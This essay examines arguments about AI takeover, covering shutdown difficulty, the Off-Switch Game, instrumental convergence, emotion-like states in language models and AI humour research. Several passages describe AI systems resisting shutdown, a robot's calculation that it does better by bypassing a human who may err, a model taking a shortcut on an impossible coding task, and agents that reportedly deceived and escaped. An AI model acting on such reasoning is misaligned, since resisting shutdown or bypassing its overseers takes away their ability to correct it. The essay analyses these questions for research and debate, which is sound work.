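Doubters can fairly reply that the most capable models need specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and mostly sit in data centres whose owners are known. A copy could not hide on an old laptop and work as well as before. But restricting the supply of new chips, one of the measures Live Science suggests, would mainly hamper the training of future models, since existing copies could keep running on chips already installed. A complete shutdown would also need the cooperation of all the companies that own the data centres, which are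 spread across different countries. As a last resort, people could black out whole regions, but this would do terrible harm to everyone who lives there.

Even a complete shutdown would leave people able to build another system. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said that computers "are there to be used" and that this fact cannot be turned off. He still thought restraint was possible, since people had held back advances before and need not use a new weapon as soon as they have it. Robert Fano, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was gloomier. He told the magazine that stopping such machines was like trying to keep a river from reaching the sea, and that people should build dams to control the flow instead.

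### Machines that people live by

The fictional treatise in Butler's *Erewhon* claims that if people lost every machine, along with the knowledge of how to make more, they would be extinct in six weeks. The claim is more plausible given that Butler counted knives, levers and clothes as machines. His point was that people cannot simply give up machines they have come to depend on, even if they would have been better off never adopting them.

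Depending on a system can lead people to tolerate more risk before they switch it off. Suppose a hospital's managers suspect that its scheduling software has a dangerous fault. Shutting it down would cost $10 million, and the failure they fear would cost $200 million. To keep their average loss as low as possible, they should shut it down once they think the chance of failure is above 5%. Ten years later, nobody on the staff remembers how to run the hospital without the software, so a shutdown would cost $100 million. The managers should now wait until the chance is above 50%, even though they are no more reckless than before.

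This kind of dependence is partly a choice. Hospitals keep generators and can rehearse working on paper, and requiring a tested fallback for every important system would make a shutdown less disruptive. But fallbacks might sit idle for years, and commercial pressure discourages paying for them.

Live Science is fairly optimistic that people would act. It compares a future AI disaster to WannaCry, malicious software that infected hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 and disrupted Britain's health service. After something worse, it expects governments to demand a pause and companies to comply, if only to limit lawsuits. That response is plausible after a disaster that people can see and survive. The argument is less reassuring about a system that persuades people it is harmless, because they would not want to switch it off.

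Wiener thought the greater danger was that people would not bother to switch machines off. In the interview, he dismissed robots taking over the earth as science fiction, unless people got into the habit of leaving everything to the machine out of laziness or cowardice, which he said would be suicide and not assassination.

### The Off-Switch Game

A machine might interfere with its off switch, since many goals give it some reason to keep running. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out mathematically when a machine would do better by letting a person switch it off.

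The game has one human and one robot. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows what the action is worth to her.

Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The average results are:

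- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- letting the human decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than the other two options, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the robot then learns from her choice.

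Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, and the human wrongly stops it one time in five. Waiting for her decision yields 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, and acting at once yields 10. The robot does better by bypassing her, even though it still wants only what is good for her.

High confidence can be enough, even without certainty. The table uses the same two possible values, +10 and −20, and assumes that a human who makes mistakes is as likely to allow a bad action as to stop a good one.

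| Robot's confidence that the action is good | How often the human errs | Act at once | Switch off | Let the human decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Never | −2 | 0 | **6** |
| 60% | One time in five | −2 | 0 | **3.2** |
| 95% | One time in five | **8.5** | 0 | 7.4 |
| 100% | One time in five | **10** | 0 | 8 |

With these numbers, the robot does better by bypassing the human once its confidence passes eight-ninths, or about 89%. Sometimes it should bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But the calculation comes out the same when the robot's confidence is misplaced, which is dangerous because a robot that is wrongly certain has reason to treat every attempt to stop it as a human mistake.

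Designers can't solve this by making a robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful to its owner, and that the loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. A company that wants its product to accept correction may therefore have to make it somewhat less capable.

The reassuring result also depends on the human knowing everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption. In one example, a woman wants an assistant program to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant's code is equally likely to suit the old system or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. New code crashes the old system, which counts as a loss of 5.

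Suppose working code is worth 3 points and running old code on the new system loses 2. If the assistant always asks permission, the woman has to guess what kind of code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which yields 0.25 on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1, because she can now infer from a request that the code is new. So the assistant does better by sometimes not asking, even though she is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. If it could tell her which code it had, asking every time would yield 1.5, the best result. Better communication can therefore restore the assistant's reason to defer, at least in a case as simple as this.

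Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limit. In their game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. A robot with another way to learn this might have reason to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

The most important assumption is that the robot wants what is good for the human. If it instead wants a high score, the action might earn it 10 points whether it helps her or hurts her. A human who never errs will stop the action 40% of the time, so the robot gets 6 points on average if it waits for her decision and 10 if it acts without waiting. Her good judgement therefore gives it a reason to bypass her. The game describes a machine that people might try to build, but training doesn't guarantee that a model has the goal its makers intended, so they can't be sure they have built one.

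In tests in 2025 and 2026, some AI models sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down, while others complied. The situations were artificial, and people kept control throughout. But the results are a good reason to have an off switch that software can't control, such as a manual breaker on the building's power supply.

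## "Machines have no emotions, so they would not want power"

A machine has reason to interfere with its off switch only if it is after something that a shutdown would prevent. Many people doubt that a machine can be after anything. A calculator does not care whether its sums come out right, and it seems odd to suppose that a much bigger calculator would care about ruling the world. People who reason this way may have either of two arguments in mind. One of them is about feeling:

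1. Nothing can want anything unless it can feel.
2. Machines cannot feel.
3. Therefore machines want nothing, including power.

The other is about evolution:

1. People seek power because natural selection gave their ancestors a drive to dominate.
2. Machines did not evolve by natural selection.
3. Therefore machines will not seek power, however intelligent they become.

People who make the argument from feeling must deny that machines have any desires, even a chess program's desire to win. Those who make the argument from evolution can accept that machines have goals, and perhaps feelings too, and deny only that domination would be among those goals.

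### Butler's potato

The fictional treatise in Butler's *Erewhon* describes a potato in a dark cellar whose shoots crawl along the floor, up the wall and out of the window towards the light. Its imaginary author credits the potato with "a certain low cunning", and takes this as a sign that either potatoes may be conscious or human thought is as mechanical as a potato's growth. The potato is also a good test of what "wanting" means, because its shoots reach the light even though hardly anyone thinks it longs to get there.

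The word "want" can refer to at least four things:

- A *felt emotion* is an experience, such as the dread a person feels before an operation.
- An *emotion-like state* does some of the work of an emotion, whether or not anyone feels it. A state that builds up after repeated failures and makes a system take more risks would count.
- A *goal* is an outcome that a system uses to choose its actions, so that it looks for another route when the usual one fails.
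- A *tendency* is a pattern of bringing something about in a range of conditions, by any mechanism at all.

The potato only has a tendency to grow towards light. Its shoots would grow just as readily towards a lamp in a locked cupboard with no soil, and it will never try another way of getting light, such as opening a shutter.

| | Felt emotion | Emotion-like state | Goal | Tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
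| Potato in a cellar | Almost certainly not | No | No | Yes |
| Chess program | Almost certainly not | No | Yes, within the game | Yes |
| AI agent repairing software | Unknown | Some evidence | Yes, at least during the task | Yes |
| Person afraid of losing a job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Evolution produces behaviour that looks purposeful without anyone wanting it. Fair Observer's *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?* points out that Darwin's theory does not require living things to consciously want to survive. Traits that help them reproduce simply become more common. Anyone who argues that machines would not seek power because they lack feelings therefore has to show that dangerous goals and tendencies cannot exist without feelings.

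### No feeling, no wanting

In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes, "grief when its valves fuse", or anger when it cannot get what it wants. Turing quoted the passage a year later and replied that people cannot directly check each other's feelings either, but politely assume that others think. He expected Jefferson to assume the same of a machine that could answer questions sensibly about a sonnet it had written.

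Neither man was discussing power. Jefferson denied that a machine could equal a brain, but a machine could have goals without coming close to that. Turing left open whether his sonnet-writing machine would feel anything.

The philosopher John Searle applied the argument to a machine takeover in "What Your Computer Can't Know", an October 2014 essay in The New York Review of Books. He had long argued that computers only manipulate symbols. In his "Chinese room" thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for matching Chinese characters, and his written replies convince people outside the room that he understands Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce understanding or any other mental state.

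The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about AI, quotes the essay's main passages in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). Searle allows that only behaviour matters when a computer flies a plane or plays chess. But he says that people who fear a malicious superintelligence fear its motive, and that the motive cannot be real without consciousness. He therefore thinks it unrealistic that computers would set out on their own to destroy humanity.

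In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts Searle's Chinese room for the sake of argument but denies that it rules out an uprising. Searle has conceded that a computer might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a duplicate would contain structures that play the role of beliefs and desires, which Häggström calls "z-beliefs" and "z-desires" (the *z* stands for zombie). If a person can come to desire the end of humanity, the duplicate can come to z-desire it, and would then act in the same way.

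Häggström also gives a more ordinary example, from chess. Chess programs adjust their own scoring through play, as Samuel's checkers program did, and one might come to place both its rooks on a particular file in certain positions, although no programmer told it to. Pointing out that the program only z-desires to put them there doesn't help its opponent. This seems to answer Searle's argument completely, because the danger comes from what a machine does, whether or not it has what Searle would call a motive.

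An essay in The Hinternet, an online magazine, argues that whether a machine wants things affects what we should predict. It criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, for treating this as a question about words. Yudkowsky and Soares write that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary". The essay also argues that much of the book's case makes sense only if machines wake up.

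The point about prediction is partly right. People can't predict what a system will do in new surroundings just from knowing that it has a tendency, as the potato in the cupboard shows. But they can test how flexibly it pursues an outcome by blocking its usual route. When an opponent closes off one way to win, Stockfish finds another, but it does nothing to affect the opponent's health or the electricity supply. Consciousness would change the prediction only if it gave a machine aims or abilities that an unconscious machine could not have.

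A more biological form of the argument is that preferences need a body. Gizmodo's *Calm Down. There is No Conscious A.I* argues that people have preferences only because their bodies feel pleasure and pain, and that information processing without such feelings has no purpose or direction. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, quoted in Berenson's *On the myth of AI consciousness*, similarly claims that a program without a body "could have no desires or emotions". The Gizmodo article says that when a robot detects a low battery and goes to a charging station, this is nothing like an animal's hunger. That may well be true, but it doesn't prevent the robot from reaching the charger.

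Some people who deny that machines feel anything still worry about controlling them. In an essay published as Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, describes AI agents as "internally hollow" and without underlying motivations, but also says that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could coordinate, deceive and escape. He has also written that controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity is "already an immense challenge", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI bots become conscious?* (2026). Suleyman is not neutral, since his main target is Anthropic, which Microsoft both competes with and buys from. But his view that a machine could be both hollow and hard to control is not contradictory.

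### Patients who could reason but not decide

The best evidence that deciding depends on feeling comes from people with brain injuries. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a patient he calls Elliot, who had a good job and a family until surgeons removed a tumour and some damaged tissue from the front of his brain. Afterwards Elliot did well on tests of intelligence, memory and language, but he seemed to feel very little, and he made a series of disastrous decisions. He could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort some documents, and he went bankrupt in a business venture that his friends had warned him against.

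Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, tested similar patients with a card game. Each card in two of the four decks paid $100, but occasional penalties left the player $250 worse off after ten cards on average. The other two decks paid $50 a card and left the player $250 better off. Healthy players gradually moved to the winning decks, while the patients kept returning to the losing ones. In a later experiment, healthy players, but not the patients, began to sweat slightly before choosing from a losing deck, even before they could explain what was wrong with it. Damasio proposes that bodily feelings mark some options as bad, so people don't have to reason through all of them.

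Other researchers dispute how much the card game shows. Maia and McClelland (2004) questioned players more carefully and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they chose well, so the sweating may have accompanied their knowledge rather than guided it. Elliot's life is harder to explain away, but he is only one case.

Even if Damasio is right, his patients give little support to the claim that a being without feelings would want nothing. Elliot kept pursuing things, including money, but did so badly. If machines resembled him, they might still want power but would be bad at taking it. Another of Damasio's patients fits the claim better. After a stroke, she hardly moved or spoke for months, and when she recovered she said that she had not been distressed and had simply had nothing to say.

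Her case suggests that people need some kind of emotional machinery to act at all. Machines may not need it, because feelings may be only one way to mark some options as better than others. A chess program scores its moves with numbers, and it doesn't get stuck when two scores are equal because it can pick one at random. Damasio's patients had lost the human way of valuing options and had nothing to replace it, whereas engineers build a different one into a machine from the start.

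### A drive that machines did not inherit

These objections do not refute the argument from evolution, because it does not deny that machines have goals. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker says that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because humans are a product of natural selection, which is a competition. Pinker sees no reason why a designed intelligence should have the same goals.

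The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made the same case in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but do not make it want to. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates. Zador and LeCun infer that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

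Doubters are right that intelligence does not produce ambition by itself, and this is a good answer to films in which a computer becomes clever enough to resent its owners. But a machine might acquire a drive like ours another way. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition between companies and between armies already amounts to natural selection among AI systems and will make them selfish, according to Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*. Human Progress replies that people domesticate AI to make it cooperative, much as they bred dogs from wolves.

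Domestication is a fair description of what developers try to do, but breeders can select only for traits they notice. The botanist Nikolai Vavilov thought that rye began as a weed in wheat fields and gradually came to resemble wheat because farmers pulled up the plants that looked different. Similarly, developers who discard every model that behaves badly in tests select for good behaviour, but also for bad behaviour that the tests miss.

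A machine can also pick up patterns of behaviour by imitating creatures that evolved, even though it did not evolve itself. A language model that continues a tyrant's speech convincingly must have learned something about how tyrants pursue power, though this is different from wanting power.

### Power as a means

The main objection to both arguments is that a machine could have reason to gain power without any desire for it. The physicist and computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this point in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He argued that, without special precautions, the robot would resist being switched off, because it could not play chess while off, and would try to gain more computing power, because that would improve its play. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless somebody counteracts it, and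 he did not assume that the robot would feel anything.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that systems with very different final goals would have reason to take the same intermediate steps, which he called instrumental convergence. These steps include staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. For example, a system that designs malaria drugs and one that trades shares could both do more with extra computers and money, and neither could continue its work if it were shut down.

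Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate. His "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. They disagree about whether a machine would pursue domination only if it were given that goal. In Bostrom's argument, the machine derives intermediate goals from the one it already has, as a traveller who wants to reach Rome comes to want a ticket. Persuasion ridicules the idea that AI systems will spontaneously "grow their own goals", but the goals Bostrom describes do not arise spontaneously.

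In a reply to doubters that MIRI reproduces, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the concern was the ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". He added that pursuing a goal can push whatever the goal leaves out to an extreme. Suppose software runs a chemical plant, and its score counts output and cost but not the temperature of the river that cools the machinery. If heating the river saves even a little money, the software will heat it as far as it can. The score could also leave out human control over the plant.

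Pinker calls such scenarios self-refuting because, he says, a machine brilliant enough to rewire people's brains would not be so stupid as to misunderstand what they had asked for. This objection conflicts with his own distinction between intelligence and motivation. A sufficiently clever machine would understand exactly what its makers had meant, but it could still lack the goal of doing it. Pinker's objection works if developers manage to give the machine that goal, and whether they can depends on training.

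### Counting goals

A small example gives a precise meaning to the claim that "most" goals favour power. Suppose a machine must choose between two paths. One leads to shutdown, which is a single outcome. The other lets the machine choose later among three outcomes, A, B and C.

A goal here is a ranking of the four outcomes from best to worst, without ties. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible rankings. The machine chooses to shut down only under the 6 that put shutdown first. Under the other 18 it takes the open path, because its top-ranked outcome lies there. So if every ranking is equally likely, the machine stays on in three quarters of cases, although none of the goals is about survival or power. If the open path led to 99 outcomes, the share would be 99%.

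Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a general version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Their machine moves between the states of a simplified world, receives a numerical reward in each state and always plans perfectly. The proof does not assume that all goals are equally likely. It takes any set of rewards and considers every way of shuffling them among the states. If one path offers an equivalent of every option on another path, plus extra options, at least half of the shuffled versions favour the path with more options.

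They also define power as a number. The power of a position is roughly the best result a machine can get from it, averaged over many possible goals. If the value of each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the shutdown position has a power of 1/2, the average value of its only outcome. The position with three open outcomes has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such values.

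Turner and colleagues warn that their theorem does not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power, because real systems rarely have all the relevant information or plan perfectly. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to many systems that plan imperfectly, such as ones that settle for any outcome that is good enough.

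### What the count leaves out

Developers train models to do what people ask, including stopping, rather than giving them random goals. Suppose 90% of trained models rank shutdown first when their operators call for it, and the other 10% have random rankings. In the small example, only 7.5% of models would then take the open path. With 99 open outcomes, the figure would rise to just 9.9%. The number of options hardly matters once training is reliable, so the theorem cannot replace evidence about how training turns out.

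Choosing a machine's goals, instead of leaving them random, can also raise the risk. A random goal might be about the number of pebbles on a beach, but companies choose goals such as winning customers or making scientific discoveries, and extra resources help with nearly all of these.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He assumed that a machine's basic desires were random and found that rational planning would still favour three kinds of choice: those that leave less to chance, those that preserve the machine's present desires, and those that give it more options later. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gaining resources, and concluded that his results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly.

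The preference for having more choices later agrees with the small example, so Gallow mainly disagrees about how much follows from it. Keeping one's options open is very different from seizing power. A student can take a broad degree to keep her options open without wanting power over anyone. For a machine, trying to seize control could also be the quickest way to lose all its options.

Suppose that, given its goal, a machine values gaining complete control at 10, working within human rules at 6, and trying for control and failing at 0. Trying for control makes sense only if the chance of success is above 60%. If the goal is so modest that working within the rules is already worth 9.9, the chance has to be above 99%. So one can believe in instrumental convergence and still expect most machines to work within human rules. That could change, because the chance of success rises as machines become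 more capable and as people put them in charge of more.

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) questions whether machines will pursue goals in the way the theory assumes. The theory fits a system that always does whatever best promotes one fixed measure of value, which no physical system can do because the calculations would be endless. Grace imagines a range of systems that starts with an ordinary thermostat. A better one might also open and close the windows. A system much further along keeps the room at 68 degrees by rebuilding the house, paying for research and founding a mining empire.

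Useful machines could stay near the thermostat's end of this range. Grace describes a robot that tidies a house by following a vast number of rules like "if this happens, do that". It would reliably tidy the house without searching for strange new ways to do so, and nothing in it would push it to become more single-minded. Similarly, a system might try to make Walmart profitable as a person would, with business plans and forecasts, and never consider manipulating the whole population. A goal may also be short-term. A player who cares only about winning the current chess game has no use for money that would arrive next year.

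Grace thinks buyers would often prefer such systems, just as employers tend to prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. But she grants that buyers also have reason to want more goal-directed systems, which save them from planning every step. She expects companies to make machines more goal-directed than is good for society, since other people bear some of the harm. In one of the futures she sketched in 2022, customers mostly wanted systems that turn an input into an output. Companies have since put great effort into agents that work through long tasks and find ways around obstacles. These agents are still nothing like her mining empire, but they are more goal-directed than the chatbots of 2022.

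She also doubts that a machine's values must match human values exactly. People have different values and mostly live together peacefully. Image generators rarely draw a face without a nose, although a programmer listing everything a face needs might forget the nose. Similarly, a machine that learned human values from many examples might get them nearly right. Grace herself notes the main exception, which is a system that only pretends to have the values its makers want and whose real values could be almost anything.

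Instrumental convergence therefore shows that a machine could have a reason to seek power even without a lust for it. It is a much weaker guide to how many real machines will act on that reason, which depends on how far ahead they plan, how much their goals demand and how well training works.

### Emotion-like states in language models

Recent research also complicates the premise that machines have no emotions. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues found patterns of activity inside language models that correspond to traits such as flattery. When they strengthened a pattern, a technique known as steering, the model showed more of the trait. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for patterns that correspond to emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

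According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the researchers began with 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud". They had the model write short stories in which characters experienced each emotion, then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, which gave them a characteristic pattern for each emotion. They then ran a large and varied collection of documents through the model and confirmed that each pattern was strongest in passages clearly linked to its emotion.

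The patterns also appeared when the model was working on a task of its own. In one test, it had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The pattern for "desperate" grew steadily stronger as its attempts failed, and the model eventually took a shortcut, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Desperation can affect people similarly. But the tests were artificial, and one used an earlier, unreleased version of the model. Anthropic says the released version rarely behaves that way.

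None of this shows that the model feels desperate. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) warns that an internal state can influence behaviour without producing any experience, and that representing the concept of an emotion is different from having the emotion. Human writing shows how fear, anger and shame relate to one another, and a model that learns to predict this writing may learn those relations too. Even successful steering does not settle the matter. A model uses its concepts to produce text, so changing a concept will change the text, just as a novelist who thinks about despair may write a bleaker chapter without being in despair.

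Better evidence would be a state that changed with the model's own history and circumstances and that the emotions in its training text could not fully explain. The "desperate" pattern did change with the model's own failures, but a story about a programmer who keeps failing might have produced it too.

This result, however, is a problem for the argument from feeling whether or not machines experience these states. If the states count as emotions, then machines have some emotions. If they don't count because nobody feels them, then something other than felt emotion can do at least part of what emotion does in people, so a machine's lack of feeling doesn't guarantee how it will act.

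### No pity either

A machine without emotions would have no envy, pride or thirst for revenge, which have caused a great many human wars. It would also have no pity or guilt. People who doubt a takeover because machines are unfeeling usually overlook this. Butler's imaginary author had already considered it, and thought it would never be safe to put much trust in "the moral sense of any machine".

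Psychopaths feel unusually little guilt or concern for others, but they still pursue money, status and control. They are an imperfect comparison for machines without emotions, because they do feel some emotions, such as anger and excitement. But they are evidence that someone can lack the feelings that restrain people and still pursue these goals.

One fair reply is that restraint doesn't require feelings any more than wanting does. A chess program has no conscience, yet it never moves a bishop like a knight. If a machine can pursue a goal using a number instead of a desire, a firm rule against harming people might restrain it without pity. Unlike pity, the rule would not weaken with tiredness, fear or anger.

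A chess program's rules cover every possible move, but nobody can list every way of harming people. Pity works even in situations that no one has foreseen. A guard may let a prisoner go because he pities him, even though no order covers that prisoner. Developers can try to train a broad aversion to harm into a model instead of listing rules, and this seems to work fairly well in everyday use. But they then depend on the aversion carrying over correctly to situations that never came up in training.

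## "Machines have no sense of humour or feeling for people, so they could not outdo us"

Supporters of the competence argument think machines lack human qualities that matter more than pity. They say that a machine could take over only if it were better than humans at dealing with people, which requires a sense of humour and a feeling for others, and that no machine will ever have either.

The argument is more serious than it sounds. To make a stranger laugh, a comedian has to guess what she expects, what she finds embarrassing and how far he can go before she takes offence. A politician facing a hostile crowd needs much the same knowledge, and so does a swindler. Humour could therefore be a good test of whether a machine understands people at all.

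### Strawberries and cream

In 1950 Turing listed some of the things that people said no machine would ever do, including being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. He noticed that people usually gave no support for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen. Most of those machines were ugly and could do only one job, so people assumed that all machines had to be like that. Turing compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

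This explains how someone could form the belief without good evidence, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Enthusiasts can make the same mistake. Someone who has watched machines acquire ten human skills may assume too quickly that they will acquire the eleventh.

Turing thought a machine might be made to enjoy strawberries and cream, but that it would be idiotic to try. He thought the inability mattered because not sharing people's pleasures may make it harder for a machine to be friends with them. This is a promising idea for doubters because it links a missing feeling to a practical handicap. Turing also thought that many claims that machines can't do something were disguised claims about consciousness. If so, the replies to the argument that machines want nothing because they feel nothing apply here too.

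A sense of humour is partly an experience and partly a skill. Nobody knows how to test whether a machine is amused, but researchers can test whether it can write jokes that people like, pick the funnier of two jokes, or explain why a joke works. A machine could be good at one of these and bad at another.

### Writing jokes

Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz of the University of Southern California compared ChatGPT 3.5 with ordinary Americans in a study published in 2024. Both completed comic prompts, such as "To be honest, listening to that was like". The 105 human writers produced more than 945 jokes and ChatGPT produced 180, according to USC Today. Other people then rated the jokes without knowing who had written them. Of the raters, 69.5% preferred ChatGPT's jokes, 26.5% preferred the human ones and 4% found them equally funny, according to Government Technology.

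Most people are not comedians, so Gorenz and Schwarz also compared ChatGPT with professional writers. They gave it headlines from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, and asked it for new ones in the same style. *AI outshines humans in humor* (Dolan, 2024) reports that the 200 people who rated both sets found them about equally funny. This is the more impressive result, though imitating a well-known style is easier than inventing one.

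The researchers concluded that "you don't need to feel emotions to tell a good joke", according to *How Funny Is AI?*, a blog post about the study. The conclusion assumes that ChatGPT feels nothing, which the experiment didn't test. A doubter could add that ChatGPT learned from jokes by people who did have feelings, so its humour may still depend on human emotion. Even so, a machine could use what it had learned.

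A study from early 2025 compared people with GPT-4o at making internet memes, which are familiar pictures with new captions. It had three groups of 50 participants, according to ZME Science: people working alone, people working with a language model, and the model alone. Nearly 100 other people rated the memes, according to Neuroscience News' *Can AI Be Funny?*. Live Science's *AI creates better and funnier memes than people, study shows* reports that the raters found GPT-4o's memes funnier, more creative and more shareable on average than those of either other group, but that people made the funniest individual memes.

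So GPT-4o was funnier than a typical person but not as funny as the funniest people. This comparison leaves out a model's ability to write a thousand jokes for very little money. If it could also tell which one people would like best, it could show them only that one. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), which describes an entry in a contest for language software, accordingly treats joke-writing as a problem of modelling what an audience prefers.

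### Picking the funnier joke

The usual test of this skill comes from The New Yorker magazine, which prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. Thousands of readers send in captions, and others rate them. Researchers can show a model two of these captions and check whether it picks the one readers preferred. In early tests, GPT-4 Turbo worked from a written description of the cartoon and was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) made the task harder by asking models to find a top-ten caption among captions ranked around 1,000th.

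Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, compared several models with 21 ordinary people and one expert on four tasks. They also trained an openly available model on step-by-step explanations of what was odd in a cartoon drawing and how a good caption made sense of it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Which of five captions belongs to this cartoon? | Which of two captions did readers prefer? | Top ten or about 1,000th? | About 30th or about 300th? |
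|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ordinary people | 53.0 | 65.6 | 54.7 | 52.3 |
| Expert | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 83.3 | 62.9 | 69.1 | 54.6 |
| Specially trained model | 69.3 | 76.1 | 62.6 | 50.9 |

Both o3 and the specially trained model did better than ordinary people on three of the four tasks. The specially trained model had picked the preferred caption only 55.6% of the time before its extra training, so a good deal of this skill can be taught. The models still made some odd mistakes, such as when a smaller version mistook a Viking for the Grim Reaper because of his weapon.

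The expert got every answer right on the first two tasks and did worse than a coin toss on the last. Vural and colleagues explain that experts value originality and craft, while the correct answer on the harder tasks depends on a popular vote. The tests therefore reward predicting what a crowd will like, which is different from good taste but would be more useful to a machine trying to influence people.

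The expert's scores come from one person, and other specialists have done better against machines. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025), five people well known in the caption contest world judged pairs of captions. Bob Mankoff, the former New Yorker cartoon editor who created the contest, did best of the five and slightly better than a model trained for the task.

Results for other kinds of comedy are mixed. Romanowski, Valois and Fukui (2025), in *From Punchlines to Predictions*, asked models and people to find the funny lines in transcripts of stand-up comedy. The best models scored 51% on the study's measure, and people scored 41%. Models did much worse with Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players give comic answers to a prompt. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) reports that three leading models' funniness ratings had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.27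 with people's ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement on the ranking and 0 means no relation. The models also gave high marks to answers unrelated to the prompt.

The Oogiri study found a possible reason. People's ratings of how funny an answer was correlated most strongly with their ratings of its empathy, while the models' correlated most strongly with novelty. If this holds more widely, the doubters have noticed a real difference, because models would be judging humour by surprise when people also want to recognise a feeling they share.

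People also disagree with one another about which jokes are funnier. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes, and all three agreed on only 31.7% of the pairs. Had they chosen at random, they would have agreed on about 25%. No machine could agree with everyone when people are this divided, so a low score may be due as much to disagreement among the raters as to the machine's sense of humour.

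### Ruined puns

The doubters' best evidence comes from puns. Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, suspected that models recognised puns by their typical wording without grasping how the wordplay worked. One of their examples is "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which plays on "drag on". Replacing "dragon" with "wyvern", another kind of dragon, removes the second meaning and therefore the pun.

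Researchers ruined each of 200 puns in four ways by replacing words, then asked seven models whether the resulting sentences contained a pun. GPT-4o did best overall, but when the new words merely sounded like the old ones, as in "a tendency to brag gone", it correctly classified only 33% of the sentences as having no pun. When the replacement spelled out the hidden meaning, as in "a tendency to prolong", it was right 59% of the time. By contrast, the models were right more than 80% of the time on randomly generated sentences. With the ruined puns, they may have been filling in the expected word, much as a reader overlooks a misprint.

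The models' explanations were also unreliable. Five native English speakers examined 80 of GPT-4o's wrong answers. In 66, the explanation relied on a meaning that the rest of the sentence didn't support, and in 50, the supposed pun was on two words that didn't sound or look enough alike.

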